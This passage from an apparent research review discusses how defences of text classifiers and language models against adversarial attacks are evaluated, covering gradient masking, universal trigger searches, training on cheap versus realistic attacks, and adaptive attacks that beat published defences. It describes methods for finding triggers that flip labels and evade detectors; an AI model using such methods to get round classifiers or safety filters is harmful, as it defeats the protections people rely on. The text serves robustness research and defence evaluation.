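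A defence can look stronger than it is even when nobody intends to deceive. One training method from image research appeared to raise accuracy under TextFooler to 56.5%, but accuracy was only 18.4% after the correction. Raina and colleagues traced the effect to a step that rescales the gradient during training. When they added this step to ordinary training, without any attacked examples, accuracy under TextFooler was 47.2% before the correction and 18.8% after it.

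Some gains survived. Training at a very high temperature, which pushes the model to separate the two labels' raw scores more widely, raised the corrected figure from 18.8% to 26.8% and lowered ordinary accuracy by one point.

All of these attacks design a separate change for each text, so the study doesn't show how much overconfidence would hinder a trigger search. The answer probably depends on the loss. Let $d$ be the gap between the raw scores of the correct and the wrong label. With two labels, the losses are

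$$-\log p(\text{wrong}) = \log\left(1 + e^{d/T}\right), \qquad -\log p(\text{correct}) = \log\left(1 + e^{-d/T}\right)$$

At a temperature of 0.01, reducing the gap from 2 to 1 lowers the first loss from 200 to 100, while the second loss stays at zero to more than 40 decimal places. The search by Wallace and colleagues lowers the first loss, so its progress should still be measurable if the program calculates the loss directly from the raw scores. The search by Song and colleagues raises the second loss, so its progress would be almost undetectable. A defence could therefore appear to stop fluent triggers when it had only stopped this search from finding them.

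### Training on cheap attacks to stop realistic ones

Even real resistance to triggers may not help against the attacks a deployed system faces. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether training on unrealistic attacks protects a model from realistic ones. Realistic attacks obey the limits of their domain. For example, modified malware still has to run. They also take longer to produce. In the malware experiment, a realistic example took 45 seconds and an unrealistic one took 0.002 seconds.

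| Domain and data | Realistic attack | Ordinary training | Trained on cheap attack | Trained on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, Rotten Tomatoes | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Text, Rotten Tomatoes | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

The percentages show accuracy under the realistic attack. For text, the low-compute training attack was DeepWordBug's misspellings and the realistic one was TextFooler. Training on misspellings gave about half the benefit of training on TextFooler against PWWS, and less against TextFooler itself. For botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, the low-compute attack changed the measurements of network traffic without checking whether real traffic could produce them. Training on it protected the model completely. For malware, training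 on the same kind of attack gave almost no protection. Even with four times as many low-compute examples, the text and malware models were less protected than those trained on realistic attacks.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing how the attacks change an example's position in the model's internal representation or, for botnets and malware, the example's list of measurements. The cosine similarity between the changes, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.89 for the Rotten Tomatoes reviews and 0.88 for the Neris botnet, but only 0.39 for malware. The two botnet attacks also relied most on the same measurement, the number of bytes sent from one network port. The realistic malware attack moved examples much further than the other malware attack did.

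The text result depends on which attacks count as realistic. Dyrmishi and colleagues include TextFooler because it replaces words with synonyms, but human judges in an earlier experiment doubted that it preserved meaning. In the botnet test, FENCE follows the gradient, so a perfect score against it could mean that training had made the gradient a poor guide for the attack. Testing with an attack that doesn't use gradients would help to rule this out.

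None of these experiments used universal triggers. Still, the explanation suggests that anyone training a spam filter on triggers should first measure whether the triggers shift the filter's internal representation of an email in the same direction as spammers' changes do. If they don't, adding more triggers to the training data is unlikely to help.

### Scores on a fixed set of triggers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. There is no reason to put more trust in a near-zero rate measured on a fixed set of SST-2 triggers. A program that deletes 100 known triggers would score perfectly on a test made of those 100, but a new search would find triggers it doesn't delete.

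A fixed set of published triggers can still show, without further testing, that a defence fails, because an attacker can copy any trigger that gets through. It can also reveal whether a new version of a classifier has brought back an old weakness. Success on the set shows only that these strings no longer work.

To support a broader claim on SST-2, researchers need to attack the defended system as a whole:

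- The search should include any filter or detector, so that it looks for triggers that both flip the label and avoid detection.
- It should run from many starting points and try other positions and lengths, and the report should give the result for the worst trigger as well as the average.
- The attacker should correct the temperature and also try a search without gradients. If random search finds better triggers than the gradient search, the defence has probably spoiled the gradient.
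- Researchers should report accuracy on ordinary reviews of both classes, the rate of false alarms, and results on small changes that ought to alter the label.
- People should check that the new triggers leave the correct labels unchanged.

All of this is feasible on SST-2, where a trigger search can take minutes. Researchers should report how much searching they did, because attacks tend to succeed more often with more computation. A defence that holds for 100 searches may fail after 10,000. Plotting accuracy against the number of searches would show whether accuracy was still falling when the researchers stopped.
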